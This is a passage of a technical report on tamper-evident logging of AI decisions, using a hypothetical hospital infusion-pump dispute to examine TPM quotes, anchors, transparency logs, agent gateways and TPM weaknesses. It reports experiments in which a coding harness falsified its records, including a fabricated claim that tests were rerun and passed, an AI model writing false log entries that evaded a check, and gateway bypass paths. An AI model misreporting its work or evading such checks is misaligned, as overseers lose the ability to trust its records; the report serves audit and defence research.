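The fix adds a line of code that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's rules, and a short rule that compares it with the nonce Veraison issued. Sokolov then submitted the same quote twice. Veraison rated it affirming in the session it was made for and contraindicated in a later one.

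Sokolov also read the code of other Veraison schemes. Three schemes for other kinds of hardware compared the nonces, but a second TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, did not. Sokolov did not run parsec-tpm, so the evidence for that gap comes only from its code. The use of an emulated TPM does not weaken the finding about tpm-enacttrust, because the fault was in the verifier, which would have treated a quote from a real chip the same way.

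Sokolov reported the gap to Veraison's developers on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that passes on the nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The proposal does not include Sokolov's comparison rule. Anyone who uses Veraison to check a decision log should therefore submit an old quote and confirm that their installation rejects it.

### Keeping the latest digest outside

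If the hospital had restarted the server during the week and fed in an edited log, the expert would need an anchor to notice.

Suppose the hospital sends an outsider the value 2870 and the record count, 5, just after the fifth record. The next week, it produces a longer log in which record 3 has been edited. The outsider replays the first five records, gets 4949 instead of 2870, and knows that somebody has rewritten the log. Sending a full quote is safer than sending a bare value, because the quote shows that a chip signed the value and includes the reset count.

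A second party, such as the pump's manufacturer or an insurer, could hold the anchors. This is cheap, but if the second party is involved in the dispute, the hospital can accuse it of inventing the digest. Having the hospital digitally sign each anchor would answer that accusation. The second party could also lose the anchors or agree to discard them.

A time-stamping service signs the digest together with the time and returns a receipt. The receipt shows that the digest existed by then, regardless of the hospital's clock. But the hospital could obtain receipts for two versions of the log on the same night and later show only the one that helped its case.

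A hospital could also show different versions of the log to different auditors. Suppose a regulator receives the original and the manufacturer's auditor receives a copy with records 3 and 4 swapped. Each log has a valid chain, so neither auditor would notice a problem without comparing final digests, which are 2870 for one log and 3274 for the other. A single TPM register cannot match both, but a hospital with two servers could feed one version to each server's chip and obtain two genuine quotes. The auditors therefore have to know which chip belongs to the pump's server.

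A transparency log makes this comparison possible without the auditors having to find each other. It is a public list, stored as a Merkle tree, that its keeper may only add to. Besides inclusion proofs, the keeper can supply consistency proofs, which show that the latest tree still contains everything from an earlier one, in the same order. If the hospital published two digests for the same five records, anyone searching for its entries would find both. If it published only one, the auditor with the other version would find that their digest did not match the published one.

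The keeper of a transparency log might also show different trees to different readers. Readers can detect this by comparing the signed tree roots they have seen, or by relying on independent witnesses who check and cosign each new root.

The time between anchors limits how much the hospital could rewrite without contradicting an outside copy. If the hospital sends an anchor every *T* seconds and logs *r* records a second, at most about *r* × *T* records are waiting to be anchored at any moment. Any delay in sending the anchor adds to *T*.

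| Time between anchors | Records waiting at 500 a second | Records waiting at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30,000 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 1.8 million | 60 |
| 1 day | 43.2 million | 1,440 |

The TPM still protects the waiting records while the server stays on. After a restart, the expert could not tell from the higher reset count which of the waiting records had changed. The hospital should therefore send an anchor immediately after each override instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

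This limit works only if the outsider notices a missing anchor. The hospital should send one on schedule even when there are no new records, so that a missing anchor always means something went wrong. The hospital could still blame a network fault, which the outsider could not easily disprove, but repeated gaps around disputed events would look suspicious.

Anchors can also narrow down when the logger wrote a record. Suppose a time-stamping service returns a receipt at 02:15:00 and the logger copies the receipt's unpredictable signature into its next record, record 3. The logger must have written record 3 after that time. If the next anchor, at 02:16:00, covers record 3, the logger must have written it before then. The expert can place the record within one minute without trusting the hospital's clock.

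### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records that tie an AI agent's activity to evidence from hardware. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing products, contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced on 25 August 2026 that it would provide neutral governance. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute also helped develop it.

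AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page for the first preview, includes a sample record. The record identifies the agent and the model, and includes digests of the model's weights and the rules in force. It also lists a measurement of the running software, the sensitivity of the data, a digest and count of the agent's tool calls, a verifier's result, and the address of an entry in a public transparency log. Much of the format comes from existing standards, including the IETF's attestation architecture.

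The sample record has no field for a person who approves or overrides a decision. In the pump case, TRACE could help show which model and rules were running, but the physician's override would need a separate record.

The first preview lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 as supported platforms, but not the TPM. All three are forms of confidential computing. Siddique (2026), who works for OPAQUE and leads TRACE, explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that such hardware keeps a program's memory encrypted and separate from the operating system, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter it. A TPM signs measurements but does not protect the running program in this way.

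TRACE's reference software, cMCP, does support TPMs. It is a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules before the call reaches the tool. On the Intel and AMD hardware, the rule check, the log and the signing key are inside the protected memory. According to AgenTrust's project description, *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the gateway measures its own code, rules and settings before it accepts any calls. With a TPM, it extends an index in the chip's permanent memory with this measurement. An expert could then check which gateway and rules the server had loaded, but an administrator might still alter the gateway while it ran.

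AgenTrust's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026) rates the assurance of its TPM option as "Medium" and that of its Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP options as "High". It warns that anyone who holds a signing key kept in software can rebuild a valid audit chain afterwards. The gateway also has a software mode, in which it signs records without any hardware evidence. A verifier therefore has to check which option produced a record before deciding how far to trust it.

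The verifier also has to check whether the gateway was enforcing its rules. In advisory mode, the gateway logs a refusal but lets the call go ahead, so a pump could speed up even though the increase was logged as denied. In silent mode, the gateway neither logs nor blocks anything. The sample TRACE record includes the mode.

According to Siddique, by 29 July 2026 the developers had tested the AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX verifiers, but not the TPM verifier, with evidence from real hardware. They had not finished the feature that places each record in a transparency log, although the sample record already has a field for it. The gateway signs one record per session by default, but operators can configure it to sign one per call. The records cover the calls that pass through the gateway and the decisions on them, but not what the tool then does. For example, a TRACE record for the pump could show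 that the gateway allowed a command to raise the rate, but not whether the pump raised it.

OPAQUE's chief executive said of AI models and agents in a press release that "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did" (OPAQUE, 2026). Siddique's account of the gateway supports a narrower claim, about which calls reached it and how its rules decided them. In *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, Mboizi (2026) adds that the evidence cannot show whether the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, and that TRACE does not record the model's internal reasoning.

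The Linux Foundation also reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Downloads can include automated installations, so the figure does not show how many organisations use TRACE or whether any auditor has relied on it. OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation originally announced that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work, but they later removed all mention of the coalition from their statements, according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

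## Missing and false records

All the checks so far compare the log with digests that the logger sent to the chip, which accepts any digest and never receives the record itself. *tpm2_pcrextend(1)*, the manual page for a command-line tool in tpm2-tools, gives an example in which the user types a register's number and a digest of the word "foo" followed by a line break. A TPM therefore preserves a false record just as well as a true one, and it can't detect that a record is missing if the logger never sent its digest.

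### Two logs that pass every check

Suppose the hospital's logger falsified the pump log on the night itself. In one version it omits the physician's override, and in the other it writes the override but names P-0471 instead of P-0417. The table uses the same invented four-digit numbers and remainder rule as the earlier example. The later records also have new digests, because each record includes the digest of the one before.

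| Event | Digest, override missing | Register | Digest, wrong physician | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller proposes 6 ml/h | 4821 | 4821 | 4821 | 4821 |
| Safety rule blocks | 1093 | 1611 | 1093 | 1611 |
| Physician overrides | None | 1611 | 5512 | 9117 |
| Pump raises the rate | 6174 | 9779 | 8025 | 4859 |
| Supervisor stops the system | 3308 | 8043 | 4417 | 5961 |

Replaying the first log gives 8043 and replaying the second gives 5961, and the chip will sign the matching value in each case. When the hospital edited the log a week later, the change was detectable because the chip still held 2870. In these two cases the chip never held 2870, so its signed value matches the log and the check finds nothing wrong.

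The missing override leaves no gap in the sequence numbers, because the logger gives number 3 to the pump's rate change. An attentive expert might still wonder why the pump made an increase that a rule had just blocked. The expert would probably conclude that the pump had ignored its own safety rule, which would suit the hospital. A record that names the wrong physician contains no such clue, and it could result from a program looking up the wrong account as well as from deliberate falsification.

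Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a hash-chained log of the steps behind AI-assisted decisions. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 random trials, and verification caught every change. But the design assumes that the software recorded each event faithfully. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Sending each record to an outside server immediately does not help either, because *Accountability of Things* (2023) points out that such a server cannot detect records suppressed before sending.

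The IETF's draft *VAP Framework* (July 2026) aims at "provably complete" audit trails for high-impact AI systems. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines a measure of completeness, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Calculating that share requires the total number of relevant actions, which an auditor cannot determine from the log alone.

### Why a valid log cannot prove that nothing went wrong

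Zhao turns this difficulty into a proof. An auditor checks a claim about an agent and may find it supported, contradicted or undecidable. A method is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. Applied to the claim that a physician approved every large rate increase last night, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a night with two large increases, both approved and both in the log. The claim is true.
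2. Imagine a second night that differs only in a third increase, which nobody approved and the logger left out. The claim is false.
3. The two logs are identical. So are their signatures, chains and outside anchors, because a record that nobody wrote changes none of them.
4. An auditor who reads only this evidence must reach the same verdict for both nights. "Supported" would be wrong for the second night and "contradicted" for the first, so a sound method can only return "undecidable".

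Zhao does not mention TPM quotes here, but the argument applies to them because a quote is a signature on a digest of the records the logger submitted. Measuring the logger helps only if the approved program records every increase and no increase can bypass that program.

The claim is easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved increase disproves it, provided that the list of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved increase, such as a record kept by someone else.

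The proof uses a simplified model, and the pump case violates three of its assumptions. First, Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, whereas a hospital that wanted to blame the physician could invent her override. The proof still applies despite this difference, because the four steps require only that omissions are possible. But a disproof becomes weaker, because an increase listed only in the hospital's log may never have happened.

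Zhao also assumes that independent record-keepers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the paper's worked example, however, other teams at the same firm run the mail gateway and authorisation server that supply the records. These teams may be independent of the people who run the agent, but not of the firm, so if the firm itself is suspected, its three logs are not much better evidence than one.

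In the model, an approval made under a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own. If a nurse approves something in a physician's open session, the approval is wrongly attributed to the physician, even if every record-keeper is honest.

These weaknesses affect what an outside record can establish, but not the negative result, which is the one that matters for a TPM log. Protecting the submitted records, however well, cannot show that every record was submitted.

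### The 28 falsified runs

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on aider, a coding assistant. Aider is a harness, the software that passes messages between an AI model and its tools and also records the run. The log's own hash chain flagged none of 28 false records, while an outside log flagged all 28.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider's record and then made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, aider added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that the model had rerun the tests and that they all passed. The test environment kept a separate ledger of the messages between aider and the model, which aider could not change.

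| Falsification | Runs | Flagged by aider's own chain | Flagged by comparison with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply left out | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Sentence added | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The comparison raised no alarm on 28 unaltered aider records. The zeros in the table were inevitable because aider hashed each record after falsifying it. A TPM would have received the same digests and given the same result. The more useful finding is that a simple comparison with an outside record caught both kinds of falsehood, although the test was easy and the researchers knew what they had changed.

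Records can also omit events when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar problem, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed the omission.

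### Recording at a gateway

One remedy is to send every command through a gateway that records it before passing it on. In the hospital, the AI controller and the physician's terminal would reach the pump only through this gateway. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the same arrangement for agents that delegate work to one another. An action that the gateway refuses never reaches its target system, whatever the model writes.

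The record is complete only if no command can take another route. *aiAuthZ* offers three ways to close such routes, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the agent's settings and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
2. The agent runs on a network whose only exit is the gateway.
3. The gateway holds all passwords and keys and uses them only after it has authorised a call.

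With the third method, a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credentials. Similarly, a pump could accept only commands signed by the gateway.

Designers can easily miss a path that bypasses their checks. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds checks on agents' actions into an operating system, originally claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a check. The author withdrew the claim after using software to list the paths on a running machine, which found 59, of which 43 passed through a check. Six of the unchecked paths went through the system-call interface, which programs use to request services from the operating system, and they remain open until a planned update.

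*CATP* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions on the local machine, has a more limited guarantee. The guarantee covers only tool calls that are included in its tests and recognised by its adapters, which translate events into a standard form.

The simplest way for a nurse to bypass the gateway is to press the buttons on the front of the pump, which leaves the gateway with no record of the change. To close this gap, the pump would have to report manual changes separately or refuse them, but refusing them could be dangerous in an emergency.

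A gateway also does little against an operator that controls it. The hospital could alter the gateway to forward a command without recording it.

### Writing the record before acting

If the pump speeds up before the logger writes the record, a crash or a dishonest logger can leave the action unrecorded. To prevent this, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires that no path through the software let an action take effect before its log entry is committed. Telling an agent to keep its own log does not meet this requirement, because a bug or a compromised operator could cause the action to happen without an entry.

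*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in finance and uses two records for each tool call:

1. The software saves a record that it is about to call the tool.
2. It calls the tool.
3. It saves a record that the call has finished.

If the server crashes during step 2, the log contains a start record but no finish record. An investigator then knows which action to check, but cannot tell from the log whether it took effect. For the pump, the investigator would check how much drug remained in the syringe or bag.

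The software also needs a rule for when it cannot save the first record. *Bounded Agents* denies the action if its evidence store is unreachable, and *CATP* blocks it if saving the audit entry fails. HardLog delays critical events on the same principle. An emergency stop has to be an exception. Each exception allows an action to happen without a prior record, so there should be few of them.

A record written beforehand describes what the software was about to do. If the tubing is blocked, the log may contain a valid authorisation for 6 millilitres an hour while the patient receives nothing. The record may also be false from the start. If the logger writes the wrong name, P-0471, and then waits for the chip before releasing the command, that name is in the register before the pump speeds up.

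Here too, the operator controls the software that enforces the order. It could install a version that sends the command without waiting.

### Withholding the key until the record exists

Cryptography can enforce the order more strictly. If an action requires a secret key that the chip releases or uses only after the register contains the right record, software that skips the record cannot carry out the action. Kotla, Rodeheffer and colleagues built such a system, *Pasture* (2012), for reading confidential files offline.

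One of their examples is a nurse who takes patients' records on a home visit. The hospital wants to know afterwards which records the nurse opened, but the nurse has full control of the laptop. Pasture works as follows:

1. The hospital sends the laptop a digest of the message that it wants to deliver.
2. The laptop's TPM creates a key pair. The chip will use the private key only when a register has the value that it would reach if the laptop extended it with that digest next.
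3. The hospital checks the chip's signed proof of this restriction, encrypts the message with the public key and sends it.
4. To read the message offline, the laptop extends the register with the digest. The register now has the required value, and the chip decrypts the message.

In the small numbers used earlier, suppose the register holds 1611 and the message's digest is 7356. The chip will use the key only when the register holds 0988. The nurse can bring the register to that value only by adding the record of access, and can't remove the record afterwards.

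If the nurse decides not to open the file, the laptop extends the register with a different value, so the register can never reach 0988. The chip signs the new register value, which proves to the hospital that nobody can open that copy of the file, even if the nurse kept the encrypted data.

Pasture also ties the key to a second register, to stop the nurse from restarting the laptop and rebuilding the first register from an older log that lacked the access. The second register reaches the required value only if a protected recovery routine has confirmed that the rebuilt log matches the latest one saved in the chip's permanent memory. If the laptop loses power before saving the latest value, recovery is impossible, so the owner loses the unopened files but cannot use the power cut to hide an access.

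Kotla and colleagues measured Pasture on real TPMs of the generation before TPM 2.0. Opening a message took about 470 milliseconds, mostly for decryption, and giving up access took 21 milliseconds if the signed proof was left for later. Creating a key took about 2.8 to 4 seconds, but the laptop could do this before the user wanted the file. The tests did not cover the whole design, because two of the three computers blocked the processor's protected mode, which the recovery routine needs, and the software did not yet run fully on the third. However, Kotla and colleagues used a computer to verify a formal proof of the design, including its protection against restarts.

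Pasture provides less evidence than an override log would need. It does not record who opened a file or why. Kotla and colleagues accept that a dishonest user can add false entries to the log, although the user cannot remove them later. Destroying the laptop prevents an audit, so Pasture treats a lost device as a failed audit. The log also does not limit what the user does with a file after the chip has decrypted it.

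The method is also difficult to use for an override because the chip needs the record's digest when it creates the key, before anyone knows when the physician will confirm or what reason she will type. The key could instead depend on a digest of the proposed action, which is known beforehand. The log would then have to contain an entry for the increase to 6 millilitres, but the physician's name and reason would still depend on an honest logger.

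The logger also could not add another record to the register first, such as a decision about another pump, because the register could then never reach the value that the key required. Pasture can use up to 13 registers to keep several requests open, which is enough for a few files on a laptop but not for a server that makes 500 decisions a second.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses transparent decryption, a design that uses no TPM and avoids the fixed register value. Several trustees each hold a share of the key. Before using a share, a trustee checks that the request appears in a public log and that nobody has removed earlier entries. This works even when nobody could predict a record's content, but the trustees have to be reachable, and enough dishonest trustees acting together could decrypt without a log entry.

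In *Tamper-Proof Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision Chains*, Kulkarni, D K and Priya R propose extending the idea to AI outputs with a Cryptographic Agent Provenance Ledger. The system would hold back every output until it had recorded the output's origin and assigned it a place in the sequence. Secure hardware would anchor the records later in batches. The proposal is untested. It would prevent an output from leaving by that route without a record, but the record could still falsely state that a human had approved the output.

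### Reconciling the log with other records

The remaining remedy is to assume that the log may be incomplete and compare it with records from elsewhere. The pump may keep its own list of commands, the network equipment may log each message, and an outside service that an AI agent uses may record each request.

Suppose the pump received 1,000 rate commands in a month and the decision log contains 997 authorised ones. The totals show only that at least three commands lack an authorisation. If 990 entries match, the pump received 10 commands without an authorisation, and the log has 7 authorisations for commands that never arrived. The expert therefore has to match individual entries by the pump's number, the exact rate and an identifier that appears in both records.

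Say that all 997 authorisations match a command. The expert then looks for other evidence about the three that remain:

| Command | What other records show | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | Same identifier as command 411; the network log shows that the server resent it after receiving no reply | One authorised command that arrived twice |
| 733 | The pump lists its front panel as the source | Somebody changed the rate by hand |
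| 868 | The command came from the server's address, with no other trace | Unknown |

Command 733 may have been proper, but a claim about the AI controller does not cover it. Command 868 is more serious. The controller may have bypassed the gateway, the logger may have omitted an authorisation, or another program may have used the same account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* contains a similar case, in which a signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Zhao treats the fourth email as undecidable because the account was shared, and recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message.

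The same verdict applies to the claim that every command from the controller had an authorisation. The claim would be disproved if the network log later showed that the controller sent command 868, and the list of authorisations was complete but didn't include it. Without such evidence, a missing record doesn't prove that a command lacked approval.

Timing alone can cause some mismatches. A command sent a second before midnight on the last day of the month may arrive in the next month, and the two clocks may disagree. The expert should extend the comparison by a few minutes on either side of the period before treating an unmatched entry as suspicious.

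Later tests by Dai and colleagues suggest that careful matching can work on records the checker has not seen. Using rules fixed in advance, their comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations in records from three harnesses. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the outside ledger. They fixed this by letting each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record. The pump comparison needs the same restriction, or one authorisation could cover two separate increases. A resend such as command 412 should be an exception only if the pump recognised the repeated identifier and did not act twice.

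The choice of second record also matters. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the record received the result, and the ledger of messages contained the same false result. A separate log of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because the test program's exit code still indicated failure. Similarly, checking what the pump delivered requires a measurement of the flow, since a copy of the messages can show only which command the server sent.

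A second record is useful only if the suspected party could not change both. The hospital may be able to clear the pump's memory, and the manufacturer, which wrote the pump's software, is also in the dispute. Dai and colleagues faced the same problem because the operator of their test environment could have rewritten the ledger. They obtained the AI provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched. The hospital could send the pump's list to an outsider each day, before anyone knew which commands would matter.

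Even if all 1,000 commands matched, the result would not cover anything missing from both records, such as a dose that somebody injected by hand. It would show that the log listed an authorisation for each command, but not that the named physician gave it.

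## How far the chip itself can be trusted

The checks on the pump log assume that the TPM calculates correctly and keeps its keys secret. If the hospital could copy the attestation key out of the chip, it could sign a quote for 4949 on a laptop, and the expert would accept the edited log that names P-0471. How hard the key is to copy depends partly on the kind of TPM in the server.

### Separate, firmware and virtual TPMs

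A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the main board, wired to the processor. The chip has some physical protection against tampering, but the wires are exposed. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks in which someone with access to the wires forces the chip to reset and then submits measurements they choose. At the hospital, that person could feed in the edited log from record 1 and obtain a genuine quote for 4949. Only an earlier quote would expose this, as is the case after an ordinary restart.

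A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of the main processor, so it has no outside wires to tap. On AMD machines, it stores its keys and permanent memory encrypted on an ordinary memory chip. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted the processor's built-in secret and decrypted everything the TPM had stored. Anyone who can do this can sign any quote without the TPM, and could in principle write an older or altered state back to the chip.

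A virtual TPM is a program that a cloud company runs for each customer's virtual machine. It keeps its keys and register values in a file. In *SvTPM*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) warn that a dishonest administrator at the cloud company could read the keys from memory or replace the file. The endorsement key also comes from software, so no chip manufacturer can vouch for it.

The customer may also be able to cheat. Cloud platforms let customers save a snapshot of a virtual machine and restore it later, and the TPM's state has to be restored with it to match. If the hospital had a snapshot from between records 2 and 3, it could restore the register to 1611 and add the edited records. The new quote would contain a fresh nonce, and the reset count and the counters would have gone back too, so nothing in the quote would reveal the change.

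| Kind of TPM | Who could forge a quote | Who could restore an old state | What the auditor must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Someone who resets the chip through its wires or extracts its key | The same person could rebuild the registers, but the permanent memory is harder to reach | The operator left the hardware alone, and the manufacturer built it properly |
| Firmware | Someone who breaks into the protected part of the processor | The same person | The operator did not attack the processor and installed its maker's updates |
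| Virtual | The cloud host's administrators | The host, and the customer if snapshots include the TPM | The host is honest and independent of the operator, and can show whether anyone restored a snapshot |

In all three cases, whoever issues the endorsement certificate could also certify a false key.

Jacob and colleagues recommend discrete chips for private keys that should never leave the TPM, because they knew of no attack that had extracted a discrete chip's entire state. An attestation key is one such key. A newer option is to build the TPM into the processor's package, as Microsoft does with Pluton. According to Lacko and Švenda, nobody can reach its wires without dismantling the casing.

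### Four classes of weakness

| Weakness | Access required | Guarantee lost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed wiring | Physical access to the open machine | Secrecy of data on the wires, and the registers' history | Encrypted sessions protect secrets, but only a different design prevents a forced reset |
| Timing leaks | Usually software on the machine, sometimes only a network connection | Secrecy of keys or of data encrypted to them | New firmware or a new chip, then new keys |
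| Flaws in TPM code | Usually administrator rights | Varies, and may include the proof that a key is in a genuine chip | New firmware and stricter checks before anyone certifies a key |
| Compromise of the host processor | A few hours with the machine | Everything in the firmware TPM | Often a newer processor |

Eavesdropping on the wires does little harm to a log that only extends a register, because the digests need not be secret. Eavesdropping matters more when the chip releases a secret, such as the logging key that Sinha and colleagues seal to a counter.

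Timing leaks arise when a chip takes slightly longer to sign with some secret values than with others. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) recovered a signing key from Intel's firmware TPM in under two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. They needed fewer than 40,000 to recover a key from a discrete STMicroelectronics chip. They also timed 45,000 logins over a local network to recover the key of a server that used the Intel TPM. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a certification that explicitly covers timing attacks, so a certificate does not rule them out. Intel released its fix more than nine months after the researchers reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics supplied an updated chip that resisted the attack.

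Many manufacturers base their TPMs on reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes, so one mistake can spread to many products. In August 2026 the group disclosed two flaws in all versions of the code up to 184 (2025). *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that someone with elevated privileges could obtain a certificate for a key that was never in the chip, then use it to falsify quotes. This defeats the usual check, in which the chip recovers a random secret to prove that it holds the attestation key. *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a timing leak that could reveal the same secret. The hospital's administrator already has the privileges that both attacks require.

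The number of products with these flaws is still unclear. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists 37 vendors and projects. As of 12 August, AMD and Intel were affected, four others were not, and the status of the other 31 was unknown. Those 31 included Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

Repairs take time because the TPM's manufacturer and the computer's manufacturer usually both have to contribute to a firmware update. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) therefore advises certificate issuers to assume that any TPM may be affected. It recommends a different procedure, in which the chip signs a description of the attestation key and the issuer rejects any key that came from outside the chip. This procedure protects against the first flaw even on an unrepaired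 chip.

For the timing flaw, the guidance recommends moving from RSA to elliptic-curve keys or setting a deadline. The attack needs about one decryption for each bit it recovers. If the fastest affected chip takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, a deadline of 100 seconds allows about 1,000 decryptions, too few to recover half of a 2,048-bit message. The guidance also warns that some chips may accept their old firmware after an update, so an auditor should repeat the check instead of relying on one successful update.

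Some flaws can be exploited without access to the machine. Moghimi and colleagues cite an earlier fault in how Infineon's TPMs generated RSA keys, which let researchers calculate a private key from the public one.

The attack by Jacob and colleagues on AMD processors required less than 200 dollars' worth of equipment and, with practice, took two to three hours on a new machine. Once they had the processor's secret, they could read the TPM's state again in about 15 minutes. They expected no repair for the processors then on sale, because the fault was in the hardware. They tested the attack on disk encryption and not on quotes, but it exposes the private keys that sign quotes.

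### When the operator owns the machine

Jacob and colleagues mainly considered a thief with a stolen laptop, for whom the two to three hours the attack needs are a serious obstacle. The hospital may own its server for years, can buy an identical one to practise on, and has good reasons to open the case, such as replacing a failed disk. It could even extract the processor's secret before the first record is written, since that secret never changes.

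The chip therefore protects much better against an administrator who wants to change a record overnight than against a hospital that faces a large claim and has months to prepare. The hospital would still need skilled help, and everyone involved would have to keep the tampering secret.

A sealed enclosure makes physical attacks easier to notice. An independent technician could fit numbered seals and replace them after each repair. But Jacob and colleagues believe making the wiring harder to reach would only delay an attacker. Seals also don't protect against timing leaks and code flaws, which an administrator can exploit without opening the case.

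With independent custody, another organisation keeps the logger and its TPM in its own building, and the hospital connects to them over a network. This protects the log only if the custodian also controls the administrator's password. The auditor then has to trust the custodian, which should not be the pump's manufacturer or a company that depends on the hospital for much of its income. The pump must also work safely when the network fails.

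A cloud host is already a custodian of this kind, and it probably has no stake in which physician approved an infusion. So although a virtual TPM is the easiest of the three for its host to falsify, it may suit this dispute better than a discrete chip in the hospital's basement. The host would have to stop the hospital from restoring old TPM states, or at least record each restoration.

External anchors protect against more of these attacks than seals or custody do, because they do not depend on the chip's secrets. A hospital with a stolen attestation key can sign any register value, but it cannot find a different log that ends in the anchored value 2870. Only the records added since the last anchor are exposed, and if the chip is compromised, they are no safer than an ordinary file. For overrides, prompt anchoring matters more than the choice of TPM. However, anchors do not confirm which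 software was running, because a hospital with a stolen key could send a false software measurement to an outsider on time.

### When an attestation key is compromised

Suppose somebody proves in October 2026 that the server's attestation key has leaked, and the issuer revokes the key's certificate. This casts doubt on every quote the key ever signed, because anyone with the key can forge a quote with any clock reading. The expert can't distinguish a genuine March quote from one forged in September. The records still replay to 2870, but the quote alone no longer proves that the chip held that value.

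A dated anchor can preserve the earlier evidence. If a time-stamping service received the quote at 02:16 on 11 March, the expert knows that the quote existed by then and can accept it if the key leaked later. The revocation notice should therefore give both the date of revocation and the earliest date the key might have leaked.

Often nobody knows when a key leaked. The flaws published in August 2026 had existed in the code for some time, so the hospital could in theory have used them in March. But the CERT Coordination Center began notifying manufacturers only on 20 April. Before then, the hospital would have had to discover the flaws itself or learn of them privately, so a quote with a receipt from March is far more credible than an undated one. Even if the key had already leaked, the receipt would commit the hospital to one version of the five records from 02:16 onwards, before the dispute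 began.

For the first of the August flaws, the Trusted Computing Group says that an issuer can also apply the new procedure to an existing key when deciding whether to revoke its certificate. If the procedure shows that the key is inside the chip, and the key's restrictions have always kept it there, the expert no longer has to worry that the hospital used this flaw to certify an outside key. The procedure cannot show whether someone copied the key through a timing leak.

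The hospital needs the chip and the key for this check, so it should not scrap the server while a dispute is possible. It also needs to archive the certificates, because some newer TPMs automatically replace their endorsement key and its certificate after a firmware repair, and an auditor would need the old certificate to check old quotes.

### Keeping evidence for decades

A patient treated as a newborn might bring a claim twenty years later, when the algorithms that protected the log may no longer be safe. If the hash function had been broken, a forger might find a second text with the same digest as record 3. A broken signature algorithm might let anyone forge the quote.

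An archive can renew its evidence while the old algorithms are still sound:

1. The archivist collects the records, the quote, the certificates, the revocation notices and all earlier receipts.
2. The archivist hashes the whole collection with a newer hash function.
3. A time-stamping service signs that digest with a newer signature algorithm.
4. The archivist adds the receipt to the collection and repeats the process before the newer algorithms become unsafe.

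The new digest must cover the full text of the records, because a digest of the old digests would still depend on the old hash function. If the hospital has encrypted personal data so that it can erase the data later, the archivist can hash the encrypted version. A late renewal is of little use, because it shows only that the collection existed after forgery had become possible.

Quantum computers are the main reason to plan ahead. A sufficiently powerful one could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key, so a forger could fake the chip's signatures without access to the chip. Known quantum methods are a much smaller threat to hash functions such as SHA-256.

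In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group announced version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification, which adds two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA is for signatures, including those made with attestation keys. ML-KEM protects secrets sent to the chip, and endorsement keys can use it. The group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) calls a TPM "PQC-ready" (for post-quantum cryptography) if it meets version 1.07 of the profile for PCs, and "PQC-upgradable" if a secure update could bring it to that standard. In late August 2026 the group's certification programme for such TPMs was not yet available, so buyers had to rely on manufacturers' claims.

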